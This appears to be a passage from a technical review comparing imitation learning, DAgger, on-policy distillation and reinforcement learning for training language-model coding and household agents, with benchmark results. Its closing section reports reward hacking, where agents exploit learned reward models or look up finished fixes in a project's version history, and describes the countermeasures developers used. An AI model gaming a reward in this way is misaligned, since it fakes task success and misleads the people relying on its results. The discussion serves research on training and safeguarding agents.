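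When a model had already been pretrained on error-free solutions, the effect of training it on the same kind of data depended on how much of the model changed. LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, brought no significant improvement. Retraining all the weights helped when there was enough data, but with that much data it resembled more pretraining. PALADIN used LoRA, which may be one reason its agents depended so much on the bank of remedies.

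Detecting an error was much easier than correcting it. Even in models trained only on correct solutions, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state detected about 60% of the model's mistakes as soon as the model had named the wrong quantity. In these problems, the text already contains everything needed to recognise the mistake. An agent that has misread a document needs a reason to doubt what it read, and then has to reopen the document, before it can recognise its mistake. The models were also small and the problems artificial, so the comparison between pretraining and fine-tuning may not hold for a large model whose pretraining text already includes debugging sessions and corrected arguments.

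### Which mistakes remain

Demonstrations work best for errors that the agent can easily notice and that do little damage, such as a timeout, a rejected command or a wrong file. A short repair usually fixes these. After both fine-tuning and RL, Xie and colleagues' agent still recovered from at most 32% of its errors in each of planning, implementation, checking and resource management. It did better only on mistakes in using commands.

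The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can make an agent more likely to suspect silent errors without making it much better at tracing their effects. Longer memory would probably help, as would demonstrations in which the expert checks a value against its source before using it. Checking first is also the only protection against irreversible errors, and an expert who does it routinely can demonstrate it without making a mistake.

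Errors that a student develops during training are harder to cover with demonstrations, because they don't exist yet when the developer assembles the data. Xie and colleagues used RL to address this, starting new attempts from failures that the current model had just produced. This raised their score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary RL. A developer who prefers imitation can instead keep collecting demonstrations from the expert during training, for example by letting it take over while the student is working.

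## What changes when the expert corrects the learner's own attempts?

An expert that stays available during training can respond to the mistakes the student is currently making. Ross and colleagues based DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) on this idea in 2011. Since late 2025, several groups have adapted DAgger to language-model agents.

### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds:

1. The expert does some tasks, and a first student trains on the recordings.
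2. Student and expert share control of new attempts. At each step of round $i$, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the student acts otherwise.
3. At every state these attempts reach, the expert names the action it would take, whoever is in control.
4. The new states and the expert's answers join all the earlier data, and the next student trains on the whole collection.
5. After the last round, the developer keeps the student that did best on a validation test.

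Suppose the student opens `cli.py` at step 1 of the date-parser task. The expert's answer for step 1 is to open `dates.py`, but the attempt continues from the student's choice. At step 2 the expert has to say what to do with the wrong file open, and its answer becomes a training example that ordinary demonstrations would rarely contain.

The expert's share $\beta_i$ falls over the rounds. The simplest schedule, which often worked best for Ross and colleagues, gives the expert full control in the first round and none afterwards.

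One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering, and a simple linear controller learned from it. More recordings of the person's own laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, each round added one lap of about 1,000 images, and the controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15.

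In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because it had never seen that position in training. Under DAgger, the early students got stuck too, but the planner labelled those positions, and later students learned to get out.

### When the loss grows linearly

Behaviour cloning's loss can grow with the square of the horizon. To see what DAgger changes, let $C_t$ be the expected total cost when the student takes the first $t$ steps and the expert takes the rest. Then $C_0$ is the expert's cost and $C_T$ is the student's, and the gap between them splits into single steps:

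$$C_T - C_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t - C_{t-1}\right) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\,\epsilon_t \;=\; uT\epsilon.$$

The runs behind $C_t$ and $C_{t-1}$ differ only in who acts at step $t$. In both, the student takes every earlier step and the expert takes every later one. If the two would choose the same action at step $t$, the costs are equal. If they would choose differently, which happens with probability $\epsilon_t$, the extra cost is at most $u$, the largest increase that one mistake can cause when the expert takes all the steps after it.

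With an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.001$, this gives:

| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The expert repairs any slip within two steps ($u = 2$) | 0.2 steps lost | 0.4 |
| A slip can ruin the whole task ($u = T$) | 10 | 40 |

In the bottom row the loss is quadratic again, because no later label can help with a slip that can't be undone.

DAgger still has to make $\epsilon$, the error rate on the student's own states, small. Each round adds the states that the current student reached to the training data. As the data grows, each round changes it less, so successive students differ less, and eventually one of them works in states much like those it trained on. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $uT$ rounds, some student's error rate on its own states is close to the lowest average error that any single available policy could have had over all the collected states. If the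 student is too small to copy the expert, that lowest error isn't zero, so some loss remains, but DAgger keeps it proportional to $uT$ instead of $T^2$.

The proof assumes a loss function that is strongly convex, roughly a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't like that, so for language models the result gives a reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it. The proof also requires far more rounds than developers use. For a fifty-step task with $u = 2$, it would require around a hundred, while the coding experiment described below used five.

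### Handing over partway through a coding task

Lauffer and colleagues simplified the method for coding agents and called their version *on-policy expert corrections*. The student starts on an issue, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and works until the end. The program rewrites the history in the expert's format without indicating that another model wrote the beginning. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

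Because the expert finishes the task, its work can be tested, and Lauffer and colleagues kept only the runs that passed. In ordinary DAgger, the expert suggests single actions that nobody carries out, so they can't be tested. The drawbacks are that the expert labels only the turns after the handover and that DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over to this method.

For the larger experiment, they first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 2,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This student and Claude then produced the shared runs. The starting student resolved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers compared different data for further training:

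| Training data | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| 2,000 runs by Claude alone | about 34.4% |
| 961 runs by Claude alone and 961 shared runs | 39.0% |
| 3,000 runs by Claude alone | 36.0% |
| 2,000 runs by Claude alone and 961 shared runs | 40.0% |

With about 2,000 runs, replacing half of Claude's own runs with shared ones gave a relative gain of 13%, and 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student. The benchmark has only 500 issues, so the 4.6-point difference at 32 billion parameters could be partly luck, though the larger datasets show a similar gap.

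The 32-billion-parameter student improved only when the loss left out the turns it had written itself. With those turns included, it resolved 31.8%, hardly more than before training. The 7-billion-parameter student scored the same either way.

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far a student's runs drift from the expert's. They had Claude and two students trained by plain behaviour cloning on Claude's runs attempt ten issues repeatedly, and used another model to turn each history into a list of 4,096 numbers. At each turn, they compared the students' histories with Claude's using the *Fréchet distance*, which measures how much two clouds of points differ in position and spread. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising afterwards. Random subsets of Claude's own runs stayed close to each other throughout.

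Cloning didn't keep the students on the expert's path. The distance from Claude doesn't measure how much of the drift was harmful, because a student that fixes the bug by another good route also moves away from Claude. If later histories are more unfamiliar, students should learn more from later handovers. Resolve rates did rise, from 31.0% for students trained on handovers in turns 0–6 to 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30, but these differences are too small to rely on.

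### Asking the teacher at every turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. Their teacher, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, chose an action at every turn, and the program randomly carried out either the teacher's action or the student's. In each of five rounds, they collected 512 runs and trained the student on the teacher's actions. They dropped runs that ended without a valid code change but didn't require the change to pass the tests.

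They compared this with three other kinds of training in the same scaffold. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs. The second was GRPO, a form of RL that compares several attempts at the same task. The third was on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and the teacher grades each token. They also tried a version of DAgger in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, but with the teacher naming an action at the student's turns too. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

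| Training | 100 held-out training-type tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 4% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 17% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixing turn by turn | 19% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat fine-tuning by 6.4 points, about twice the standard error. Its lead over on-policy distillation was smaller, but DAgger also scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter student (27.3% against 23.4%).

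The comparison is unfair to some of the alternatives. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks and started from a model that rarely solved anything, and it learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. Its 8.2% is therefore weak evidence of what RL can do after imitation. Fine-tuning had only 684 trajectories, while DAgger could draw on up to 2,560 runs. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training samples, using the smaller student and 100 of the benchmark's issues. Fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger reached 26%, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

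During data collection, the teacher also took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. Even when the student took 40% of the turns, the chance of it taking five given turns in a row was about 1%, so the data contained few long stretches of the student's own turns. The student apparently remained weaker than the teacher. The teacher solved 684 of the 2,338 training tasks, or 29%, while the best student solved 19% of the held-out tasks from the same collection.

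To check for covariate shift directly, Li and colleagues let the 4-billion-parameter student work alone on 100 tasks at several points in training and measured how much its token probabilities differed from the teacher's. The measure is the reverse KL divergence, explained below, and zero would mean perfect agreement:

| | Before training | At its lowest | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | about 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.126 |
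| DAgger | about 0.27 | 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Further training on the teacher's histories eventually made the student agree with the teacher less on its own. DAgger avoided this reversal.

They also had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the smaller student's failures on SWE-bench Verified. Expressed as shares of all issues attempted, the categories come to:

| | Resolved | Wrong fix | Wrong file | Code that doesn't run | Nothing submitted |
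|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11% | 30% | 9% | 3% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning | 23% | 42% | 18% | 15% | 2% |
| On-policy distillation | 23% | 47% | 14% | 13% | 2% |
| DAgger | 27% | 45% | 14% | 11% | 2% |

Ordinary imitation was enough to teach the student to finish and submit its work. The student submitted the wrong file or broken code on 33% of all issues after fine-tuning and 25% after DAgger. About half of that improvement came from more resolved issues, and the rest from more fixes that ran but were wrong. Li and colleagues also report that, among runs that ended without a submission, repetitive loops were less common with DAgger, but each method had only about ten such runs.

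### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole trajectory and the teacher never acts. The teacher reads each history and calculates how probable it finds what the student wrote. Li and colleagues followed a recipe that Kevin Lu and the company Thinking Machines Lab published in October 2025. For a history $h$, training minimises the *reverse KL divergence* from student $\pi_\theta$ to teacher $\pi_e$:

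$$D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid h) - \log \pi_e(a\mid h)\right].$$

The expectation is over the student's own actions, so each sampled action in effect gets the weight $\log\pi_e - \log\pi_\theta$. Suppose the student opens `dates.py` half the time and `cli.py` the other half, while the teacher would open `dates.py` 99% of the time and `cli.py` 1%. Opening `dates.py` gets a weight of +0.68, and opening `cli.py` gets −3.9. In practice each token gets its own weight, so a fifty-step run produces thousands of weights.

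Distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell closed models often don't provide, but DAgger needs only the teacher's actions. Distillation also works poorly at first when the student is weak, because the teacher scores long runs that went wrong early. Early in training, with about 3,000 samples, Li and colleagues' smaller student resolved 13% of 100 benchmark issues after distillation and 20% after DAgger.

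A further weakness concerns actions the student almost never takes. Suppose that after a mistake the teacher would choose the repair 90% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time, and that there is one alternative. Training changes the network's raw score for the repair, the number it later converts into a probability. If $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ the teacher's, the expected push on that score is

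$$q - p \approx 0.90 \;\text{ when copying the teacher's actions,}$$

$$p\left(\log\frac{q}{p} + D\right) \approx 0.009 \;\text{ with the reverse KL divergence.}$$

The second push is about a hundred times weaker, because the student has to try the repair before the teacher can approve of it.

### Mistakes that distillation didn't repair

This weakness matters if avoiding failure depends on a few rare repairs. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld's household tasks, where a program can calculate the shortest remaining solution at any point. The paper calls an action a *pivotal mistake* if it lengthens that solution or makes the task impossible. Of 262 failed runs by three Qwen3 models, 155 contained at least one. The first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of a possible 30, and the models then used 18 to 21 more turns on average without recovering.

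He and colleagues replayed 72 of the failures by the 8-billion-parameter model from the first pivotal mistake and intervened in different ways:

| Intervention | Replays that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The right action at one later turn | 17% |
| The right action instead of the mistake | 59% |
| The mistake stays, but the next two actions are right | 58% |

Taking two good steps after the mistake helped as much as avoiding it. So in these tasks the harm $u$ from a single mistake is usually small, which is the condition for DAgger's linear bound. Mistakes were much harder to recover from in the desktop workflows that Hu and colleagues studied.

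Here, the teacher for standard on-policy distillation was a copy of the student with extra information, not a stronger model. Training reduced failures from 79% to 56% of held-out tasks, but failures after a pivotal mistake only fell from 51% to 49%. The student learned to avoid the exact action it had taken before, but it still gave the right action a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn.

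In PivotOPD, a method proposed by He and colleagues, a teacher reads each finished run together with its result, picks a few turns where the student may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. At those turns, a reverse KL loss moves the student away from the mistake. For the one or two turns after the mistake, the teacher suggests a repair. The student sees the suggestion and writes out reasoning that leads to the repair, then trains on that text with the suggestion removed. Because the text contains the repair, the student no longer has to find it by chance.

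In one replay, the student had picked up a tomato instead of the egg it was supposed to heat. The untrained model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg, while the trained one put the tomato down and fetched the egg. Across the 72 mistakes, an 8-billion-parameter student trained with PivotOPD recovered more than three times as often as one trained with standard distillation.

Better recovery didn't always raise the overall success rate by much. On ALFWorld, a 1.7-billion-parameter student completed 73.7% of tasks with the full method and 72.5% with a version that taught only avoidance, using a stronger weight. Choosing the turns at random lowered the completion rate to 62.6%. With a different student on SWE-bench Verified, PivotOPD raised the resolve rate by 3.2 points, while standard distillation raised it by 0.2. PivotOPD's loss also includes ordinary RL on the results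 of whole runs, so the 3.2-point gain can't be credited to the teacher's corrections alone.

### On-policy data with one-step scores

Li and colleagues describe these methods by the histories they train on, the actions they train on and the weight each action gets:

| Method | Histories | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert's | Expert's | Always 1 |
| DAgger | Mixed | Expert's | Always 1 |
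| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | Teacher's log-probability minus the student's |
| RL | Student's | Student's | Advantage, based on the result |

In DAgger and on-policy distillation, the student's earlier choices affect which histories it trains on, so it learns to continue from its own mistakes. But the score for each action still doesn't depend on what happens next. The training signal is therefore myopic, as in behaviour cloning, because step 1 gets no credit for making later steps easier.

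Some of the versions tested do use the results of whole runs. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs that passed the tests, and PivotOPD uses results both in its RL loss and in the teacher's choice of turns. Li and colleagues' DAgger comes closest to purely one-step training, since it filtered the student's runs only by whether they ended in a valid submission.

### An expert on call

All of these methods need an expert that can respond to new situations throughout training. This was easy in the racing game, where 20 laps of about 1,000 images each, at five images per second, amount to little more than an hour of steering.

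Coding takes far more expert input. Li and colleagues' five rounds come to roughly 100,000 turns if a run lasts about 40 turns, and each turn needs a teacher action. A 30-billion-parameter model can supply these actions, and the whole experiment ran on four A100 processors. A programmer who needed one minute per turn would take about 1,700 hours. Each turn would probably take longer than a minute, because the programmer would first have to understand the learner's half-finished attempt.

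Human experts would find it easier to take over from the student once per run, since they would have to read its work only once and could then continue the task normally. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using human experts as a possible extension but tested only models as experts. PivotOPD uses expert help at only a few turns per run, though a person would have to read the whole run to choose them.

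He and colleagues also tested PivotOPD without a stronger teacher. Their 8-billion-parameter student identified the corrections by reviewing its own finished runs. PivotOPD still did better than the other methods they tested under the same condition, but on ALFWorld the student scored 10.2 points lower than it did with the stronger teacher.

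## Why did developers add reinforcement learning after imitation?

DAgger lets a student practise in situations it has reached itself, but it needs an expert that already knows what to do there. Developers give three main reasons for adding reinforcement learning: the company with the best model has no stronger one to copy, an agent has to learn from the states its own actions lead to, and only the result of a task can show which steps mattered.

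### Learning without a stronger teacher

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on language models that write out long reasoning before they answer, the company DeepSeek argued that a model trained to reproduce human reasoning is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and can't discover better methods that people don't use. Its researchers therefore applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations.

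In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution, ran test cases on code, and gave a further reward for the right format. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

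This model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek did use imitation. It fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples before RL, fine-tuned again on selected outputs afterwards, and finished with more RL. Demonstrations made the model readable and more broadly useful, but it could learn to solve hard mathematics problems without them. (R1-Zero did have the benefit of pretraining on text, much of it by people.)

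Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar reason for coding agents. Their method, they write, "eliminates the need for strong teacher models". They had Qwen2.5-72B attempt 7,249 software issues ten times each and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. Many of its early failures came from badly formatted commands, so they left those steps out of the loss. They then trained it with RL in two stages, the second with a longer context window and twice as many turns:

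| | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | Solved in at least one of ten attempts | Issues from May | Issues from June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After copying its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first RL stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second RL stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The last two columns come from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that adds new issues every month. The first RL stage improved results on all the tests. The second hardly changed them on the newer issues, and its gain on SWE-bench Verified may come partly from the longer context window, which the model also had during testing.

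The agent had no better model to learn from, but its resolve rate more than tripled overall, and the two RL stages nearly doubled it, from 20.5% to 39.0%. A developer who has a better model can get further by copying it. The 32-billion-parameter student in *SWE-Master*, less than half the agent's size, reached 57.8% through imitation alone. The base models and scaffolds differ, but probably not by enough to explain the 19-point gap.

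RL can also make a student better than its teacher. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models from random weights, first by imitation and then by RL. In one type of task, the agent receives an incomplete household instruction and must ask for the missing details before acting. The 26-billion-parameter expert completed 67.9% of the test tasks. After imitation, a 5-million-parameter student solved about half of a set of validation tasks, and after RL it completed 74.4% of the test tasks, averaged over three runs.

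In a shopping task, the student finished at 67.2%, just below its expert's 70%. The expert had already learned the task through RL, which may have left less for the student to discover.

### Why copying won at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations, but found them useful for smaller models. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base, training the model to copy R1's outputs worked better than applying RL directly.

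Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tested this independently. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 solve each one once. They kept every solution, including the 15% with wrong answers, and fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter base model on them. For comparison, they used three models that other groups had trained from this base with RL and no demonstrations:

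| Training | Problems used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024, solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 46.9% |
| RL (SimpleRL) | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.7% |
| RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 65.9% |
| RL (DAPO) | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 71.3% |
| Copying R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 82.7% |

DeepSeek's own student model of the same size scores 72.6% on AIME 2024, according to *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B*, a page from DeepInfra, which hosts the model.

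As in Minecraft, RL could reinforce only what the model sometimes did. Hu and colleagues counted words in the models' solutions. R1 and its student often wrote "wait", "perhaps" or "alternatively" when questioning a step or trying another approach. The base model almost never used these words, and neither did the models trained from it with RL. RL changed how often those models used some of the base model's mathematical terms, but it didn't introduce the habit of reconsidering.

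R1-Zero, by contrast, suddenly began using "wait" more often during training. Its much larger base model presumably reconsidered its steps often and usefully enough for RL to reinforce the habit. The training run was also long, so model size may not be the only cause.

The habit of reconsidering matters more than the words that signal it. When Hu and colleagues prevented the student from writing those words, its accuracy fell but remained comparable, and it tried other ways to signal that it was reconsidering.

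The comparison also leaves out most of the compute behind the winning method. The 920 solutions contain what R1 had learned from its own RL, so copying them passed on the results of a long search with little extra compute. The two findings are consistent because a developer with a small model can copy a large one that has been through RL, but the developer of the large model has nothing comparable to copy. The students, at 61.2% and 72.6%, still score below R1-Zero, as we would expect from the ceiling argument.

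### What practice had to fix in a coding agent

In *SWE-Master*, Song and colleagues added reinforcement learning to a student model that had already learned from stronger teachers. Their stated aim was to get the model to "explore and internalize complex verification strategies beyond simple behavior cloning". For each update, the student made four attempts at each of 32 issues, with up to 150 turns and 90 minutes per attempt.

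Early in this stage, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, turns or tokens before the agent submitted anything, so they earned no reward. When Song and colleagues tested the code from those attempts, they found that 24.3% had already fixed the issue. Training therefore treated about 5% of all attempts as failures even though they contained a working fix. The agent had kept rewriting and rerunning its own tests, some of which were stricter than the issue required. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

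To solve this, they had the program submit the code whenever an attempt reached a limit, and gave half credit if it passed:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent submits a working fix} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the program has to submit it} \\ 0 & \text{if the fix fails the tests} \end{cases}$$

Suppose one of four attempts submits a working fix, one has a working fix but never submits it, and two have faulty fixes. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the other three:

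| Attempt | Weight without forced submission | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|
| Working fix, submitted | +1 | +0.83 |
| Working fix, not submitted | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Faulty fix (each of two) | −0.33 | −0.5 |

Without the rule, training would make every step of the second attempt less likely, including the ones that found and fixed the bug; the rule makes those steps more likely instead. Submitting in time still earns more reward. Song and colleagues also told the agent after every turn how many turns it had left.

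Another group's agent, DeepSWE, had become more stable when its developers ignored the attempts that ran out of time. In *SWE-Master*, doing the same led to collapse. Song and colleagues suspect the results differed because DeepSWE went into RL without the imitation stage and trained on easier issues. Song's team also dropped the penalty for drifting from the imitation policy, a penalty that the StarCraft and Minecraft agents had needed.

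After RL, the agent ran tests and edited code more often. Many of its attempts took 120 to 140 turns, while the imitation student tended to submit earlier. The student was trained only on successful demonstrations of at most 100 turns, which probably included no examples of what an expert does when it still doubts its fix at turn 130.

This supports the argument that agents need to learn from states they reach themselves. It supports RL less clearly, because DAgger also provides such states, and in the 8-billion-parameter comparison DAgger did far better than RL that started from a weak model. RL has the advantage of needing only a way to test the result, so nobody has to know the right action at turn 130.

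### How much RL added to the same model

The best way to measure RL's contribution is to test one model before and after it. In the following table, the scores for Liu and colleagues come from their agent *KLong*:

| Model | Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Song and colleagues, 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% |
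| Liu and colleagues, 106 billion | PaperBench | 55.9 | 62.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, 106 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 60.8% | 62.8% |

With 500 issues, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about three percentage points. Chance might therefore produce a gain almost as large as the larger *SWE-Master* model's 3.6 points. The smaller model's gain of 5.8 points is more convincing.

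A full attempt at reproducing a paper could take *KLong* 12 hours. Waiting that long for each reward would have made RL impractical, so Liu and colleagues stopped the attempts after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. The score rose to 57.3, then 58.7, then 62.6. Each stage brought more training and a longer time limit, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from either one. The final agent beat its teacher, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 8 of the 20 papers, but the teacher had the higher average.

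Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *FC-SWE*. They trained the released version of Qwen3.5-4B in two ways, then tested the original and both trained versions under the same conditions. One version received ordinary RL, with eight independent attempts per issue. When an attempt failed, the other version tried again from the original code, after seeing its rejected fix and the test output. Each attempt kept its own reward, so a successful retry didn't change the reward for the earlier failure.

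| | First attempt succeeds | Either of two attempts succeeds | Retries that succeed after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary RL | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| RL that includes retries | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

Ordinary RL made the agent better at recovering from failed attempts, even though its training never included retries. But the released model and the model trained with ordinary RL both did better when they started again without a report on the failed attempt than when they were given one. Only the model trained to retry with such reports benefited from them.

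In ordinary use, an agent may not get test results that show it failed and why, so the last two columns describe a favourable case. The first column doesn't depend on this help. The model trained on retries also had more attempts to learn from, which may explain part of its lead over ordinary RL. Familiarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the gains, because Liufu and colleagues used different scaffolds for training and testing.

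### Which steps mattered

Outcome rewards show which steps mattered only on average over many attempts, which is known as the credit assignment problem. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider this a central difficulty for coding agents, whose attempts can run to hundreds of steps. They add a model that scores the intermediate steps against a list of criteria. They also object to plain imitation of successful attempts, because these often contain repeated searches and unnecessary commands that the student learns to copy.

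DeepSeek made the opposite choice for R1-Zero, avoiding learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or final answers, because it had found that large-scale RL tends to exploit their errors. Developers thus have to choose between a test result, which gives little guidance, and a judge, which gives more but is easier to fool.

Rewards can help even when they contain no new information, and it isn't obvious why. Gokul Swamy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, for models trained on human preferences between answers. A developer can train the model on the preferences directly, or first train a reward model on them and then use RL. The reward model learns only from those same preferences. Under idealised assumptions both routes lead to the same policy, but in practice RL often does better.

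Swamy and colleagues explain this by arguing that recognising a good answer can be simpler than producing one. When it is, a reward model can learn to do it from limited data, and RL then only has to search the policies that the reward model scores highly instead of all possible policies. In their summarisation experiments, RL's advantage disappeared when they made the summaries so short that writing one was about as simple as judging it.

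Developers have a stronger reason to use RL when a program can run tests. Checking a bug fix is usually easier than writing one, and the test results give the agent information about its own attempts that the demonstrations didn't contain.

### New abilities or more reliable use of old ones

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned how much RL really teaches, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

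$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate with a single attempt rises from 27.5% to 47.5%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with RL did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts. They concluded that RL of this kind mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, whereas copying a stronger teacher can add new ones.

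In one reply, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained for longer and on more varied tasks. They report that their model solved some problems its base model failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure because an AIME answer is a whole number, which a model with many attempts can reach through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the models trained with RL kept their lead as the number of attempts grew.

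The experiments described above give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes better use of old ones. SimpleRL raised its model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 27.3% with one attempt, but only from 46.9% to 48.7% with eight, which looks like better use of old abilities. DAPO, starting from the same base model, raised the eight-attempt score to 71.3%. The share of issues that Golubev and colleagues' coding agent solved in at least one of ten attempts rose from 31.0% to 58.4% over the whole of training. Ten attempts are too few to rule out that the original model would eventually have solved the same issues. But a model that often gets its commands wrong may need an enormous number of attempts to complete a fifty-step task, so the distinction matters less in practice.

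In *SWE-Master*, RL seems to have mostly made the agent more reliable. Song and colleagues let each model make eight attempts and had another model predict which would pass the tests. Choosing attempts this way raised the model trained only by imitation from 57.8% to 70.2%, and the one also trained with RL from 61.4% to 70.8%, so imitation alone was almost as good. But eight attempts take roughly eight times as much computation on every issue, while RL improves each single attempt.

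### Does RL generalise better?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In one, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model had to navigate streets, and the change was in how directions were expressed. RL improved performance under the changed rules. SFT helped under the original rules, but under the changed rules it made performance worse than before training.

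Chu and colleagues still found fine-tuning useful as a first stage, because their base model didn't follow instructions well enough for RL to work without it.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. If every example states the same rule, the model can ignore the rule and still predict the expert's answer. When they both varied the instructions during fine-tuning and included written reasoning in the demonstrations, the fine-tuned models adapted to new rules and harder problems about as well as models trained with RL.

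The contrast isn't simple for agents either. The SWE-ZERO student trained only on Python, yet it became much better at fixing issues in other languages. RL on research papers improved *KLong*'s model only slightly on other tests. The model solved 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15.

RL can also teach a model habits that fit only the training reward. DAPO rewarded only whole-number answers. Its model scored 68.0% on MATH500, down from the base model's 70.1% before RL, although MATH500 problems are generally easier. They also have other kinds of answers, and Hu and colleagues think the whole-number restriction may have caused the drop. Fine-tuning on R1's solutions to AIME problems, which also have whole-number answers, gave 93.8% on MATH500.

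How well a model generalises therefore seems to depend heavily on the variety of the tasks and on what the demonstrations or rewards leave out. Jiang and colleagues found that researchers were increasingly combining imitation and RL between 2023 and 2025. Some newer training methods no longer keep them in separate stages. One uses imitation when the model is doing badly and RL when it is doing well. Another gives the model the first part of an expert's answer, trains on that part by imitation, and applies RL to the model's own continuation.

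### What else the rewards taught

An agent trained on outcomes may find ways to earn the reward without doing the intended work, a problem called *reward hacking*. Song and colleagues blocked the commands that show a project's version history, both when they collected demonstrations and during RL, to keep their agent from looking up finished fixes there. A student trained by imitation can still copy a teacher's shortcut, but it isn't rewarded for finding one of its own.

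The risk of reward hacking is greater when a model assigns the reward. DeepSeek used models of human preferences to make R1 more helpful, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second RL stage, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. In *KLong*, a model grades the agent's work, so Liu and colleagues used a different judge for training than the benchmark uses. This made it harder for the agent to learn the official judge's weaknesses. They also blocked access to the papers' original code.

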